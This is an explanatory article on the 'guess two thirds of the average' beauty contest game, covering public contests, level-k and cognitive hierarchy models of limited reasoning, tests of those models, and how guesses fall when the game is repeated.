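A week to think may have led the take-home students to guess lower numbers without leading them to zero. Nagel and colleagues suggest that time to think increases the number of equilibrium guesses. About 7 percent of the take-home students chose the equilibrium, compared with none of the Bonn students, but the two groups came from different universities. Classroom students from the same course in Barcelona are a better comparison, and an estimated 14 percent of them guessed near zero, against 7 percent of the take-home students. The take-home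 students guessed near 15 more often. They were also free to talk to each other, which may have affected their guesses.

### Later and larger contests

Thaler repeated the *Financial Times* contest in 2015, with a travel bag and a signed book as the prize. He reports in Chicago Booth's *Keynes’s ‘Beauty Contest’* that 583 people entered, fewer than half the 1997 number, which he puts slightly lower, at 1,382. The average guess was 17.3 and the winning guess was 12, almost the same as 18.9 and 13 in 1997. Many readers again chose 0, 1 or 22, and a few pranksters chose 99 or 100.

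The *New York Times* ran a far larger contest in August 2015. According to The Aperiodical's *New York Times puzzle is pure game theory* (2015), the newspaper asked readers in the headline whether they were smarter than 49,485 others. The blog Wait But Why then held the same contest for its own readers. Its post *Can You Guess What Other Readers Are Guessing?* plots both sets of guesses. Their shapes are nearly identical, but the blog's readers had a lower average.

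The blog received 5,101 entries and threw out 161, including a string of 13,670 nines. The remaining 4,940 averaged 22.96, so the winning number was 15. The most common guesses were 0 and 1, followed by 33 and 22. Multiples of 10 were also popular. Some of these readers had played before. The blog's author, for example, had already guessed 17 in the *New York Times* contest.

Two large public contests produced averages closer to those of Nagel's students than to those of *Financial Times* readers. The 19,196 people who entered a 2005 contest in the Danish newspaper *Politiken* guessed about 33 on average. Bühren and Frank (2009), in *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*, report an average of 32.2 from their online contest, which gave a target of 21.48. They suggest that people who play online put less thought into it than people who enter a newspaper or magazine contest.

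Classroom-style games have also moved online. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 76,035 people who played economic games on the MobLab platform between 2015 and 2023. The beauty contest with p = 2/3 is one of seven games in the collection, so fewer than 76,035 people played it.

### What a guess of 22 can mean

A guess of 22 is the right answer for anyone who expects an average of 33, and players can expect that for many reasons. Some get there by two steps of reasoning, assuming that everyone else is at step 1 and will guess 33. Another player might expect a mixed group in which a third say 50, a third 33 and a third 16, which also averages 33.

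Others may pick a number in the low twenties on a hunch. Nagel's neighborhood of step 2 with p = 2/3 runs from 20 to 25, both round numbers that people might choose without calculating. Multiples of 10 were popular among Wait But Why's readers, which suggests that at least some people do this.

In the chess contest, two different methods led to nearly the same guess, so the numbers alone don't show which method a player used. The three best guesses were 21.473, 21.463 and 21.46. Two of these players explained that they expected most people to say about 33 and took two thirds of that. The third, who came closest, had asked various groups of people, including mathematics classes, the same question before entering.

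Nagel and colleagues counted 21 *Spektrum* readers who said they had run their own trial of the game. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14 percent of all entrants. Quite a few other readers entered the guesses they expected into a spreadsheet, with large groups at 33 and 22, and calculated the best reply.

The most thorough entrant was a reader named Matthias, who organized the newsgroup experiment with 150 people. The winning number in that experiment was 14.81. He entered 14.2 in the magazine's contest and narrowly lost to 14.7. Nagel's intervals would classify him as a step 3 player, but he got his number from the experiment.

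## How well do models of limited reasoning explain the guesses?

Two models of limited reasoning, level-k and the cognitive hierarchy, turn Nagel's steps into a theory of what players believe about each other. Both describe a group's first guesses much better than the equilibrium does. They predict what one person will do from one game to the next far less reliably, and economists still disagree about how many players reason as the models assume.

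### Two ways to picture the other players

The level-k model grew out of work by Nagel and by the economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson in the mid-1990s. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks a number at random. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and gives a best reply. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. If the best reply is p times the expected average, the guess at level k is

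x(k) = p × x(k − 1) = p^k × x(0),

where x(0) is the average guess at level 0. Random guesses between 0 and 100 average 50, so the formula gives the same numbers that Nagel got by counting steps from 50. The level-k model adds a belief to each of them, namely that all the other players stop exactly one step earlier.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed a less extreme belief. In their model, a player who takes k steps of thinking expects a mixture of all the players who take fewer. If f(h) is the true share of players who take h steps, the player at level k believes that the share is

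g(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

for each h below k, and that nobody is at level k or higher. So the player judges the relative numbers of less sophisticated opponents correctly but wrongly assumes that no one else thinks as hard. Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption with psychological evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill. The guess at level k is p times the average that the player expects from this mixture.

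The model also needs the true shares. Camerer and colleagues use the Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!,

in which the single number τ is the average number of steps. They reason that every extra step puts more strain on working memory, so the number of players at level k, compared with the number at level k − 1, should shrink as k rises. In a Poisson distribution, this ratio is τ/k. When they estimated the share at each level separately, up to level 7, the fit improved by less than 1 percent in four of the five data sets they checked.

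With τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player. A level-2 player therefore expects 40 percent of the others to average 50 and 60 percent to guess 33.3. That gives an expected average of 40 and a guess of 26.7, two thirds of the average. A level-3 player expects 28 percent at level 0, 41 percent at level 1 and 31 percent at level 2, which gives an average of 35.9 and a guess of 23.9.

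| Level | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Guess, level-k | Guess, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 1% | 6.6 | 22.5 |

Guesses fall more slowly in the cognitive hierarchy because players at every level still allow for people who pick at random or take only one step, which keeps the expected average high. Each further level also contains fewer players, so it changes the average less. When τ = 1.5, the average guess of the whole population is 33.5, and a player's guess stays above about two thirds of that, or 22.3, however many steps the player takes.

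The two models therefore differ on whether thinking harder brings a player closer to the target. In this population, a level-3 player who follows the level-k formula guesses 14.8 and misses the target by more than 7. One who follows the cognitive hierarchy formula misses by less than 2, and players at higher levels come closer. Camerer and colleagues count this in favor of their cognitive hierarchy model, since a level-k player's beliefs get further from the truth as k rises.

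A cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 can't explain the peak near 15 among newspaper readers. With τ = 3, guesses at the highest levels approach about 16, which is closer to the winning numbers in those contests. The model doesn't predict a guess of zero at any level in a large group, whatever the value of τ, so it can't explain the roughly 13 percent of newspaper readers who chose the equilibrium. The level-k model has nearly the same problem, because a player starting from 50 needs ten steps of reasoning to get below 1.

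Across 24 sets of beauty contest data, the median estimate of τ was 1.61, and values between 1 and 2 also fitted the results of nearly 100 games of various kinds. Camerer and colleagues acknowledge that the level-k model fits about as well. The cognitive hierarchy model makes one clearly wrong prediction for the two-person beauty contest. Zero is the best reply to any guess in that game, so the model predicts that everyone who takes at least one step of reasoning will choose it, or 78 percent of players if τ = 1.5. More people do choose zero with two players than with three, but far fewer than the model predicts.

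In a September 2026 paper, *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026) give a formula that contains both models. A player at level k weights each lower level h in proportion to

q^(k − h) × f(h),

where q is a number between 0 and 1. With q = 1, this is the cognitive hierarchy. As q approaches zero, all the weight moves to level k − 1, and the formula becomes level-k. With q = 1/2 and τ = 1.5, levels 1, 2 and 3 guess 33.3, 25.0 and 20.6, exactly as they would in a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 3. Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret q as a measure of how representative a sample of opponents a player sees. Someone who looks at a leaderboard that shows only the players ranked nearby, for example, will think the whole field is more sophisticated than it is.

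*Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) discusses whether a player's "level" refers to how deeply the player reasons or to a restriction on what the player believes. For example, a level-2 player who guesses 22 may be unable to reason any further, or may be able to reason all the way to zero but expect everyone else to guess 33.

### How much depends on level 0

Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt published a second major set of beauty contest experiments in 1998, using groups of three or seven players and multipliers of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) reports that most players' first guesses in these experiments were consistent with between zero and three rounds of iterated dominance. Ho and his coauthors used first-round guesses to estimate the share of players at each level. Camerer and colleagues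 report that such estimates put many players at levels 0, 1 and 2, with a median of 1 or 2.

Ho and his coauthors also re-estimated Nagel's data and found more level-0 players than she had, largely because the two methods allow level-0 players different ranges of guesses. With p = 2/3, Nagel classified students as step 0 only if they guessed between 45 and 50, and she left guesses such as 60 or 80 unclassified. In a statistical model where level-0 players can pick any number, guesses of 60 and 80 most likely come from level-0 players, as do many guesses that fall between the steps.

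Researchers have a technical reason to let level-0 players choose any number. The usual estimation method multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each guess people made, so if even one guess has a probability of zero, the whole product is zero, however well the model fits the other guesses. Camerer and colleagues explain that random play at level 0 prevents this. It also means that the model assigns any guess it can't otherwise explain to level 0, whether or not the player was thinking.

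The average assumed for level 0 also affects the guesses at higher levels. If level-0 players average 43.5 instead of 50, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 of the level-k model guess 29, 19.3 and 12.9. A guess of 29, which Nagel's method leaves in the gap between steps 1 and 2, then exactly matches level 1.

Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, tried to observe level 0 more directly by having people play in teams of two. Each partner sent the other a suggested number and a written message supporting it. Both then entered a final number, and one of the two, chosen at random, counted for the team. Players had a reason to explain their thinking well because a good message could persuade their partner. From these messages, Burchardi and Penczynski worked out where each player's reasoning had started. The starting points did not differ significantly from 50, and nearly 60 percent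 of the players above level 0 started from exactly 50.

This is good evidence that many people begin at the middle of the range, and it doesn't depend on inferring steps of reasoning from a distribution of guesses. But about a third of the players did not reason strategically at all, and their guesses were not spread evenly over the range. The usual assumption about level 0 therefore seems to describe what strategic players imagine more accurately than what unstrategic players do.

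Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015), in *Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games*, recorded guesses while people were still thinking. Sixty New York University students had three minutes to guess two thirds of the average guess of eight students who had played earlier, and they could change their number as often as they liked. At the end, the computer picked one second at random, and a student could win $10 only with the number selected at that moment. Students therefore had an incentive to enter a first guess quickly and update it whenever they thought of a better one.

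Numbers above 64 are weakly dominated in this version of the game. Agranov and colleagues called a student naive if they selected one at any time after the first 40 seconds, and 46.7 percent did. Only about 10 percent finished on such a number, so a researcher who saw only the final guesses would have missed most of the naive students. Three students who all finished on 33, and whom a researcher would normally put at level 1, had reached it through completely different sequences of selections.

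| | Naive students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Average number over the three minutes | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Average number of changes | 51 | 9 |
| Average time of last change | 163 seconds | 97 seconds |

The naive students averaged close to 50 throughout, as the models assume. Their final numbers averaged 43.5, but with so few students the difference from 50 is not statistically significant. The other students gradually chose lower numbers.

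Some of the naive students may have understood the game. Any given second had only a 1 in 180 chance of counting, so a student could try out 80 for a moment with little effect on their expected pay. Agranov and colleagues show that the method did not distort the final guesses, which were statistically indistinguishable from those of a control group who had the same three minutes and were paid only for their last number. They also got the same qualitative results when they ignored the first 60 or 90 seconds instead of the first 40.

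Estimates of the share of players at level 0 range from Nagel's few percent to nearly half, partly because the researchers were measuring different things. A Poisson hierarchy with τ = 1.5 implies 22 percent. Many users of the level-k model assume the share is zero and treat level 0 as something that exists only in the minds of level-1 players.

### Is p times the average really the best reply?

Both models assume that a player who expects an average of 50 should guess 33.3, the expected target. But when only the closest guess wins, the expected target is generally not the best reply. Breitmoser (2012), in *Strategic reasoning in p-beauty contests*, objects that players who gave best replies at each step would not produce the sequence 50 × p^k.

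In the earlier example with three players and p = 2/3, the best guess against two random opponents was about 25.8, so a level-1 player should choose that. A level-2 player expects both opponents to guess 25.8, and any lower number, including zero, beats them. The theory gives no reason to choose one of these numbers over another, so a level-3 player has no definite level-2 guess to respond to.

Larger groups have the same problem. If everyone else in a very large group guesses 33.3, the target is 22.2, and any number between 11.1 and 33.3 is closer to it than 33.3 is. A player who expects those guesses would expect to win the full prize with 12, 22 or 33. The standard level-2 guess of 22.2 is only the middle of this range. In his 2010 working paper, Breitmoser reports that the sequence of best replies is still not unique if players must allow for a small chance that the others act unexpectedly.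 He also finds that the level-k model fits considerably worse when the best replies are modeled exactly.

One defense of the level-k model is that players aim for the target because that is simpler than working out their chances of winning. This is plausible, but the model then describes people following a rule of thumb rather than fully rational people with mistaken beliefs about others.

Breitmoser's own explanation relies on noise. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better guesses more often than worse ones, but not always. In the most common version, the probability of choosing a guess is proportional to

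e^(β × expected payoff of the guess).

If β is zero, players choose at random, and as β grows without limit, their choices approach best replies. Each player correctly judges how noisily the others choose and so expects some high numbers, which can keep guesses well above zero. In a group of 15, an average player has only a 1 in 15 chance of winning the prize, so many guesses have similar expected payoffs and even a little noise can spread the guesses widely.

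A related model, noisy introspection, does not assume that players' beliefs are correct. A player thinks about what others will do, what those others think, and so on, and each layer is noisier than the one before. Breitmoser found that mixtures of quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection described six data sets better than mixtures of level-k players did. He argues that these models also explain the choices economists usually assign to levels 2 to 4.

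Costa-Gomes and Crawford, by contrast, think the first-round data look nothing like equilibrium play with noise, because the guesses have separate spikes that move with the multiplier, to 50 × p, 50 × p² and 50 × p³. They compare the spikes to the spectral lines that identify a chemical element. The comparison is fair for the most popular guesses, since smooth noise doesn't explain why so many players guess exactly 33. But a statistical fit uses every guess, including the many far from any spike, and a model of noisy choice may well describe those better. The two positions are compatible if some players count steps from 50 and others choose more loosely.

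*Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) combines the approaches in a model with two parameters. One sets how reliably players choose the better option, and the other sets how quickly their capacity to reason runs out. Players make more errors at each further layer of reasoning about other players' reasoning. Depending on the two parameters, they behave approximately as in level-k, quantal response equilibrium or Nash equilibrium.

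### Games that tell the explanations apart

In the standard beauty contest, different ways of thinking lead to the same guess. With p = 2/3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2. A player also guesses 22.2 if they eliminate the dominated guesses once, assume the others pick at random from the remaining range of 0 to 66.7, and multiply the midpoint by 2/3.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford therefore designed 16 two-person games in which the explanations lead to different guesses. Each player has their own lower limit of 100 or 300, upper limit of 500 or 900, and multiplier of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. A player earns more the closer their guess is to their multiplier times the partner's guess. Breitmoser's objection doesn't apply because this rule rewards any close guess, not just the closest one.

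Suppose both players must guess between 300 and 900, and your multiplier is 1.3 while your partner's is 0.7. The main types of player would then make these guesses in your place:

| Type | Expected guess of partner | Own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 600 | 780 |
| Level 2 | 420 | 546 |
| Level 3 | 546 | about 710 |
| One round of elimination, then the midpoint | 465 | about 605 |
| Equilibrium | 300 | 390 |

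A player is very unlikely to guess the exact level-2 number in game after game by chance, because each game allowed between 200 and 800 different whole-number guesses. A single guess of 546 could still be luck. The 88 students had little opportunity to learn as they played, since they got no results between games and had a new partner each time.

Of these 88 students, 43 guessed within 0.5 of a single type's guess in at least 7 of the 16 games. Twenty were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, and 8 made equilibrium guesses. Nobody fitted the type who eliminates dominated guesses and then takes the midpoint. This is some of the strongest evidence that people count steps from a midpoint rather than eliminate dominated guesses as theorists do. It also suggests that the students at levels 1 to 3 understood the game and wanted the money, since confused or spiteful players would be unlikely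 to match a type's guesses so closely.

The other 45 students are harder to describe. Most rarely made dominated guesses, so they were probably not choosing at random. Costa-Gomes and Crawford checked whether any student's guesses matched another student's better than they matched a type, and which limits and multipliers each student had looked up on the screen. After both checks, 33 of the 88 students had no clear type. They could reliably classify the other 55, including 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2 and 10 who played the equilibrium.

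The results are much weaker in a test that used the beauty contest itself. In *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types in a number guessing game*, Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014) asked 106 American workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to make one guess for each of six multipliers from 0.3 to 1. The workers entered all six guesses before seeing any results, and the winner for each multiplier got $50.

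Hahn and colleagues tested all versions of the two models at once, covering any belief a player might have about level 0 or the mixture of lower levels. In every version, a player's guess is zero when p is zero and rises at an increasing rate as p increases. For example, a level-2 player who starts from 50 guesses 4.5 at p = 0.3, 12.5 at 0.5 and 24.5 at 0.7. They estimated that only about 26 percent of workers made guesses that followed such a curve, even though their statistical analysis started from assumptions that favored the models.

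The figure probably understates level-1 play. A level-1 player guesses 50 × p, which is a straight line, so a small error can make the estimated curve bend either way. Hahn and colleagues note that many workers' estimated curves were nearly straight, and for almost a quarter of the workers the curve was about as likely to bend one way as the other. But a curve of the right shape doesn't prove step-by-step reasoning. Many workers had copied the guesses shown in the instruction video for p = 0.3 and p = 0.4, and some of them then added the same amount for each further multiplier.

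Asking players what they expect is another way to separate the explanations. *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) describes how two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may both decide always to betray their partner, one because she expects random play and the other because she expects betrayal. Gill and Rosokha count the first as level 1 and the second as level 2, which the choices alone could not reveal. They classify a player only if both the choice and the stated belief fit a level. A guess of 22 in a beauty contest likewise doesn't reveal what the player expected others to do.

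### Does a person stay at the same level?

If a level measures something lasting about a person, someone at level 2 in one game should be at level 2 in similar games, or at least remain at a higher level than the people who were at level 1. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested this with ten games. Six were guessing games from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment. The other four were "undercutting games", in which players choose from a table of payoffs and players at higher levels pick lower-numbered options.

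Players' levels were fairly consistent across the undercutting games, but their levels in one guessing game had virtually no correlation with their levels in another. Even the ranking of players changed, so knowing which of two people had reasoned further in one guessing game was no help in predicting which would do so in the next. Short tests of strategic and general intelligence mostly did not predict levels in either set of games.

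Exact matches to the level-k numbers were also much rarer than in the original experiment. Georganas and colleagues think the instructions explain this. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's students read longer instructions and passed a test in which they calculated best replies for themselves and their partners. Such a test may screen out confused players, but it may also teach people to think as the level-k model describes. The new players had no such training, and many do not seem to have calculated best replies at all. When Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one guess was best whatever the partner did, very few people chose it, and overall behavior hardly changed.

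Earlier studies had made the models look better, partly because their tests were easier to pass. Stahl and Wilson estimated each player's type from nine games and called it stable if the player's choices in three further games implied at least a 15 percent probability of the same type. 35 of 48 players met this standard. In a later experiment with eye tracking, which Georganas and colleagues also review, only 8 of 17 players kept the same type in at least 95 percent of random resamplings of their own choices.

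In *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024) looked for inconsistency in people's depth of reasoning across five classes of games. They found it both between classes and among games of the same class. In the working paper, they report that most people were inconsistent even in extremely closely related games, which they could see directly from the choices without a statistical model. Confusion, random errors, changed incentives and low cognitive ability could not easily explain the pattern. Changing beliefs about how deeply the other players reason, the most natural defense of the level-k model, could not easily explain it either.

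The distribution of levels in a group can be fairly predictable even when individual levels are not, because people who move up may replace others who move down. For this reason, Camerer and colleagues suggest τ = 1.5 as a reasonable forecast for a new game. But Georganas and colleagues found that, although the distribution was nearly the same in all their undercutting games, it was quite different from one guessing game to another.

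The models do best in games that closely resemble the beauty contest. In *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) paid players partly for matching a multiple of the others' average and partly for guessing an unknown number from two hints. When everyone saw the same hints and matching the others mattered most, many players followed a level of reasoning, and those who did so at the start kept to it or moved to a higher one in later rounds. When one hint was private, very few players followed any level, even if matching the others mattered most, and those who began at one often abandoned it or dropped to a lower one.

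## Why do guesses fall when the game is repeated?

Guesses fall mainly because players stop reasoning from 50 and start from the last average. Someone who takes two steps of reasoning in every round will guess lower each time, because the average they start from keeps dropping. Players also seem to learn how many steps to take, and many settle on about two. There is only weak evidence that they take many more steps with practice.

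### How the average can fall without deeper reasoning

After the first round, every player knows the last average and can use it as a new reference point. If everyone takes d steps of reasoning from it, the next average is

A(t) = p^d × A(t − 1),

where A(t) is the average guess in round t. When p is below 1, p^d is below 1 as well, so the average shrinks by the same proportion every round. It approaches zero even if d never rises.

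If p = 2/3 and everyone reasons two steps from the previous average (d = 2), each average is 4/9 of the one before. Nagel's students averaged 36.7 in the first round. Starting from there, the predicted averages for the next three rounds are 16.3, 7.3 and 3.2, and the average drops below 1 in round 6. If everyone takes only one step, it doesn't drop below 1 until round 10.

| Average guess with p = 2/3 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
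|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes two steps | 36.7 | 16.3 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Everyone takes one step | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 10.9 |
| Nagel's session 5 | 37.7 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Nagel's session 4 | 39.7 | 28.6 | 20.2 | 16.7 |

Among Nagel's four sessions with p = 2/3, guesses fell fastest in session 5 and slowest in session 4. By round 4, the average in session 5 had fallen about as far as if everyone had taken two steps each round, but the drop from round 1 to round 2 corresponds to about 1.5 steps and the drop from round 3 to round 4 to about 2.8. In session 4, the average fell more slowly than if everyone had taken one step each round.

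This doesn't mean that the typical player in session 4 took less than one step, because a few high guesses can hold up the average of a whole group. Suppose half the players take two steps, a quarter take one, and a quarter simply repeat the last average. The new average is then

1/2 × 4/9 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.64

times the old one, which gives 36.7, 23.5, 15.0 and 9.6. Nagel's other two sessions with p = 2/3 ended close to this, at 8.3 and 8.7, so a group in which two steps is the most common choice can easily look slower than the two-step calculation.

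In this calculation, the fall in guesses depends on players knowing the previous round's average. Grosskopf and Nagel also attribute the fall to information and adaptation, not to players reasoning further on their own.

### What Nagel's students did in rounds 2 to 4

The median guess fell in every round of every session with p below 1.

| Session | p | Median, round 1 | Median, round 2 | Median, round 3 | Median, round 4 | Average, round 4 |
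|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 17 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 30 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.57 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 14 | 6 | 2.1 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 33 | 29 | 14 | 10 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 35 | 17 | 9 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2/3 | 28 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 8.3 |
| 7 | 2/3 | 33 | 20 | 12.5 | 8 | 8.7 |

Individual students also usually guessed lower than in the round before, in 135 of 144 cases with p = 1/2 and 163 of 201 with p = 2/3. The medians fell by a larger percentage with p = 1/2, and the difference is significant at the 5 percent level. The formula implies this difference, since a step halves the reference point when p = 1/2 but lowers it by only a third when p = 2/3.

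Hardly any students had reached zero by the fourth round. With p = 1/2, more than half guessed below 1, but only three of the 48 chose zero. With p = 2/3, only one of the 67 guessed below 1. The students were right to stay above zero, because Nagel found that zero was never the best reply to the others' guesses. Even in session 3, which got closest to the equilibrium, the last average was 0.4 and the target was 0.2, so a guess of 0.2 would have beaten a guess of zero.

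The sessions with p = 4/3 are a useful comparison because the best guess stayed at 100 from the second round on. The share of students who chose 100 rose from 16 percent in round 2 to 59 percent in round 3 and 68 percent in round 4. Some of those who still guessed lower wrote that they were trying to pull the average back down, or that a share of the prize was too small to bother with. In a room of 17 people, 68 percent choosing 100 means about 12 winners splitting 20 marks.

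When p is below 1, the target moves every round, so a player has to predict how far the average will fall next. Nagel therefore sorted the guesses in rounds 2 to 4 by the number of steps from the last average, with no gaps between the categories. For example, if p = 2/3 and the last average was 36.7, she counted any guess between about 13.3 and 20 as two steps. The table shows the percentage of students in each category.

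| Steps from the last average | p = 1/2, round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | p = 2/3, round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the last average | 10 | 6 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 6 |
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 27 | 13 | 15 | 21 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 31 | 60 | 29 | 31 | 46 | 48 |
| 3 | 25 | 13 | 23 | 12 | 18 | 25 |
| More than 3 | 4 | 4 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Guesses in the two-step category were the most common in every round, with both multipliers. In each of the first three rounds, that category also contained the best reply in at least five of the seven sessions. As in the first round, the average tended to land about one step below the reference point, which put the target about two steps below it.

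However, the steps are much less distinct after the first round. First-round guesses bunched around 50 × p and 50 × p², but Nagel found no significant bunching around the corresponding numbers in later rounds. In their comments, students mostly wrote only that the average would go down, and fewer described a precise calculation. With p = 2/3, two steps from the previous average is 44 percent of it, so someone who guesses a bit less than half the previous average lands in the same category as someone who multiplies it by 2/3 twice.

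### Sudden high guesses

In sessions 1 and 2, the average rose in the last round while the median kept falling. The rise was larger in session 2, where the average went from 3.8 to 13.0 and the median from 3.3 to 0.57. The target in that round was 6.5, so a student who took two steps from 3.8 and guessed about 0.95 missed by more than 5.

Very few people caused this. In the fourth round, only 4 of the 48 students with p = 1/2 guessed above the previous round's average. But if 15 people average 4 and a sixteenth guesses 100, the group's average is 10. Players who use that average as their next reference point will then guess higher too. With p = 1/2, a two-step guess in the following round would be 2.5 instead of 1.

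Duffy and Nagel (1997), in *On the Robustness of Behaviour in Experimental "Beauty Contest" Games*, had groups of students guess half the average, median or highest guess. In the sessions using the average, some players guessed higher in the third or fourth round than they had in either of the first two. Duffy and Nagel suggest that frustration may have been the reason. Guessing high would have cost these players little, since with 16 players and a prize of 20 marks, a player's average winnings are 1.25 marks per round, less than a dollar.

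Stahl (1996), in *Boundedly Rational Rule Learning in a Guessing Game*, reanalyzed Nagel's data and noticed several guesses of 100 in rounds 3 and 4. Players who start from a low average can't reach 100 by any number of steps of reasoning, and he thought these players were "more interested in aggravating their peers than in winning". He accounted for them by adding a type of player who picks a number at random every round and never learns. He estimated that about 6 percent of the students were of this type.

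Players who would never guess 100 themselves may still have to allow for someone else doing so. Someone who expects the average to be 1, but thinks one person may guess 100, has a good reason to guess higher than the usual steps of reasoning imply. Duffy and Nagel point out that a player who could reason much further may then look like one who stops early. Nagel thought the winner-takes-all rule might provoke guesses like 100 and slow the approach to zero.

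### Correcting the last mistake

Nagel explains the later rounds with learning direction theory, which Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker first proposed. It predicts that players look back at the last round, work out whether they should have guessed higher or lower, and adjust in that direction. The theory doesn't require them to form beliefs about anyone else's reasoning, and it doesn't predict how much they will adjust.

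In the beauty contest, the thing that players adjust is the guess relative to the last average, not the guess itself. Nagel calls this ratio the adjustment factor:

adjustment factor = own guess / average of the previous round.

In the first round, she divides by 50 instead. The best factor is the target divided by the same number, and players can work it out only after the round. Players whose factor was too high should lower it next time, and those whose factor was too low should raise it.

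In Session 7, the average guess was 36.4 in round 1 and 26.5 in round 2. The target in round 2 was 17.7, so the best factor was 17.7 / 36.4, or 0.49. Suppose one player guessed 30 in round 2, a factor of 0.82. The theory predicts a lower factor in round 3, which means a guess below 30 / 36.4 × 26.5, or 21.8. Suppose another player guessed 15, a factor of 0.41. This was too low, so the theory predicts a higher factor in round 3, which means a guess above 10.9. If that player guesses 12, the factor has risen, so the player is reasoning less deeply, as the theory predicts. The guess still falls because the reference point has dropped from 36.4 to 26.5.

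Nagel left out the players who had just won all or part of the prize, since they had made no mistake to correct. In the remaining cases, 73 percent of the changes went in the predicted direction (67 to 78 percent across the seven sessions). A simpler idea, that players lower their factor every round whatever happened to them, was right only 58 percent of the time. Nagel concluded that learning direction theory explained the later rounds better than increasing depth of reasoning did.

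Nagel tested the figure of 73 percent against 50 percent, which is too low a standard because players could fit the theory about three quarters of the time without learning anything. A player who uses an unusually high factor in one round will probably use a lower one in the next, just by chance. Suppose players drew a new factor at random every round from the same distribution, and half of all draws were above the best factor. A draw from the upper half is, on average, higher than three quarters of all draws, so the next one would be lower 75 percent of the time. Likewise, after a draw from the lower half, the next one would be higher 75 percent of the time. These players would therefore fit the theory in 75 percent of cases. If two thirds of the draws were too high, the figure would still be 72 percent.

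Duffy and Nagel used the same standard in their 12 sessions and also found that most players adjusted in the predicted direction over the first four rounds. In the game that based its target on the highest guess, many players found early on that they had guessed below the target, and most of these reasoned less deeply afterward. If practice generally made players think harder, they would have reasoned more deeply instead.

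The theory did worse in longer games. Duffy and Nagel ran one ten-round session of each game. In the session that used the average, most players adjusted as predicted in only four of the last six round-to-round changes. Duffy and Nagel think this is because the theory uses only the previous round. The previous target is a good guide when guesses fall steadily, but a sensible player gives it less weight when somebody has just pushed it up with a guess of 100.

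### Learning how many steps to take

Stahl thought that players learn which of four rules to follow: take zero, one, two or three steps from the last average. In his model, each player begins with a strong leaning toward one rule. After every round, players see which rules would have come close to the target and lean more toward those.

If w(j) is a player's leaning toward rule j, it changes from round to round according to

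new w(j) = 0.60 × old w(j) + 0.17 × g(j),

where g(j) measures how likely rule j was to produce the number that would have won. The probability of using a rule is proportional to e^w(j). Stahl estimated the two weights from Nagel's data. The first is below 1, so old habits fade, and the second determines how strongly players respond to the latest result. In round 1, a player uses their favorite rule 89 percent of the time and each of the others about 4 percent.

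The next table shows the estimated chance that a player who starts out favoring zero steps uses each listed rule as the game is repeated. The rest of the time, the player takes one step.

| Round | Session 4: zero steps | Two steps | Three steps | Session 5: zero steps | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 4% | 4% | 89% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 7% | 57% | 25% | 7% |
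| 3 | 28% | 51% | 7% | 27% | 38% | 26% |
| 4 | 13% | 71% | 5% | 10% | 23% | 62% |

In both sessions, the player stops using zero steps. In the slow session 4, they move to two steps and stay there. In the fast session 5, they have mostly moved on to three steps by round 4, because three steps came closer to the target in round 3. The average in that round halved from 20.2 to 10.0, so the target was 6.7. Three steps from 20.2 is 6.0, while two steps is 9.0. In session 4, the target in round 3 was 13.5, and two steps from the previous average gave 12.7, much closer than the 8.5 from three steps.

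Taking more steps than everyone else therefore doesn't help a player win until the others take more steps too. In Stahl's simulations of the whole four-round game, players who started by favoring two steps won 0.37 prizes on average. Those who started with three steps won 0.21, hardly more than the 0.19 won by those who started with none.

Stahl compared his model with several alternatives. The model that fitted worst by far was one in which everyone always takes one step from the previous round's average. A model in which players keep their favorite rule and never learn from results also fitted much worse than Stahl's.

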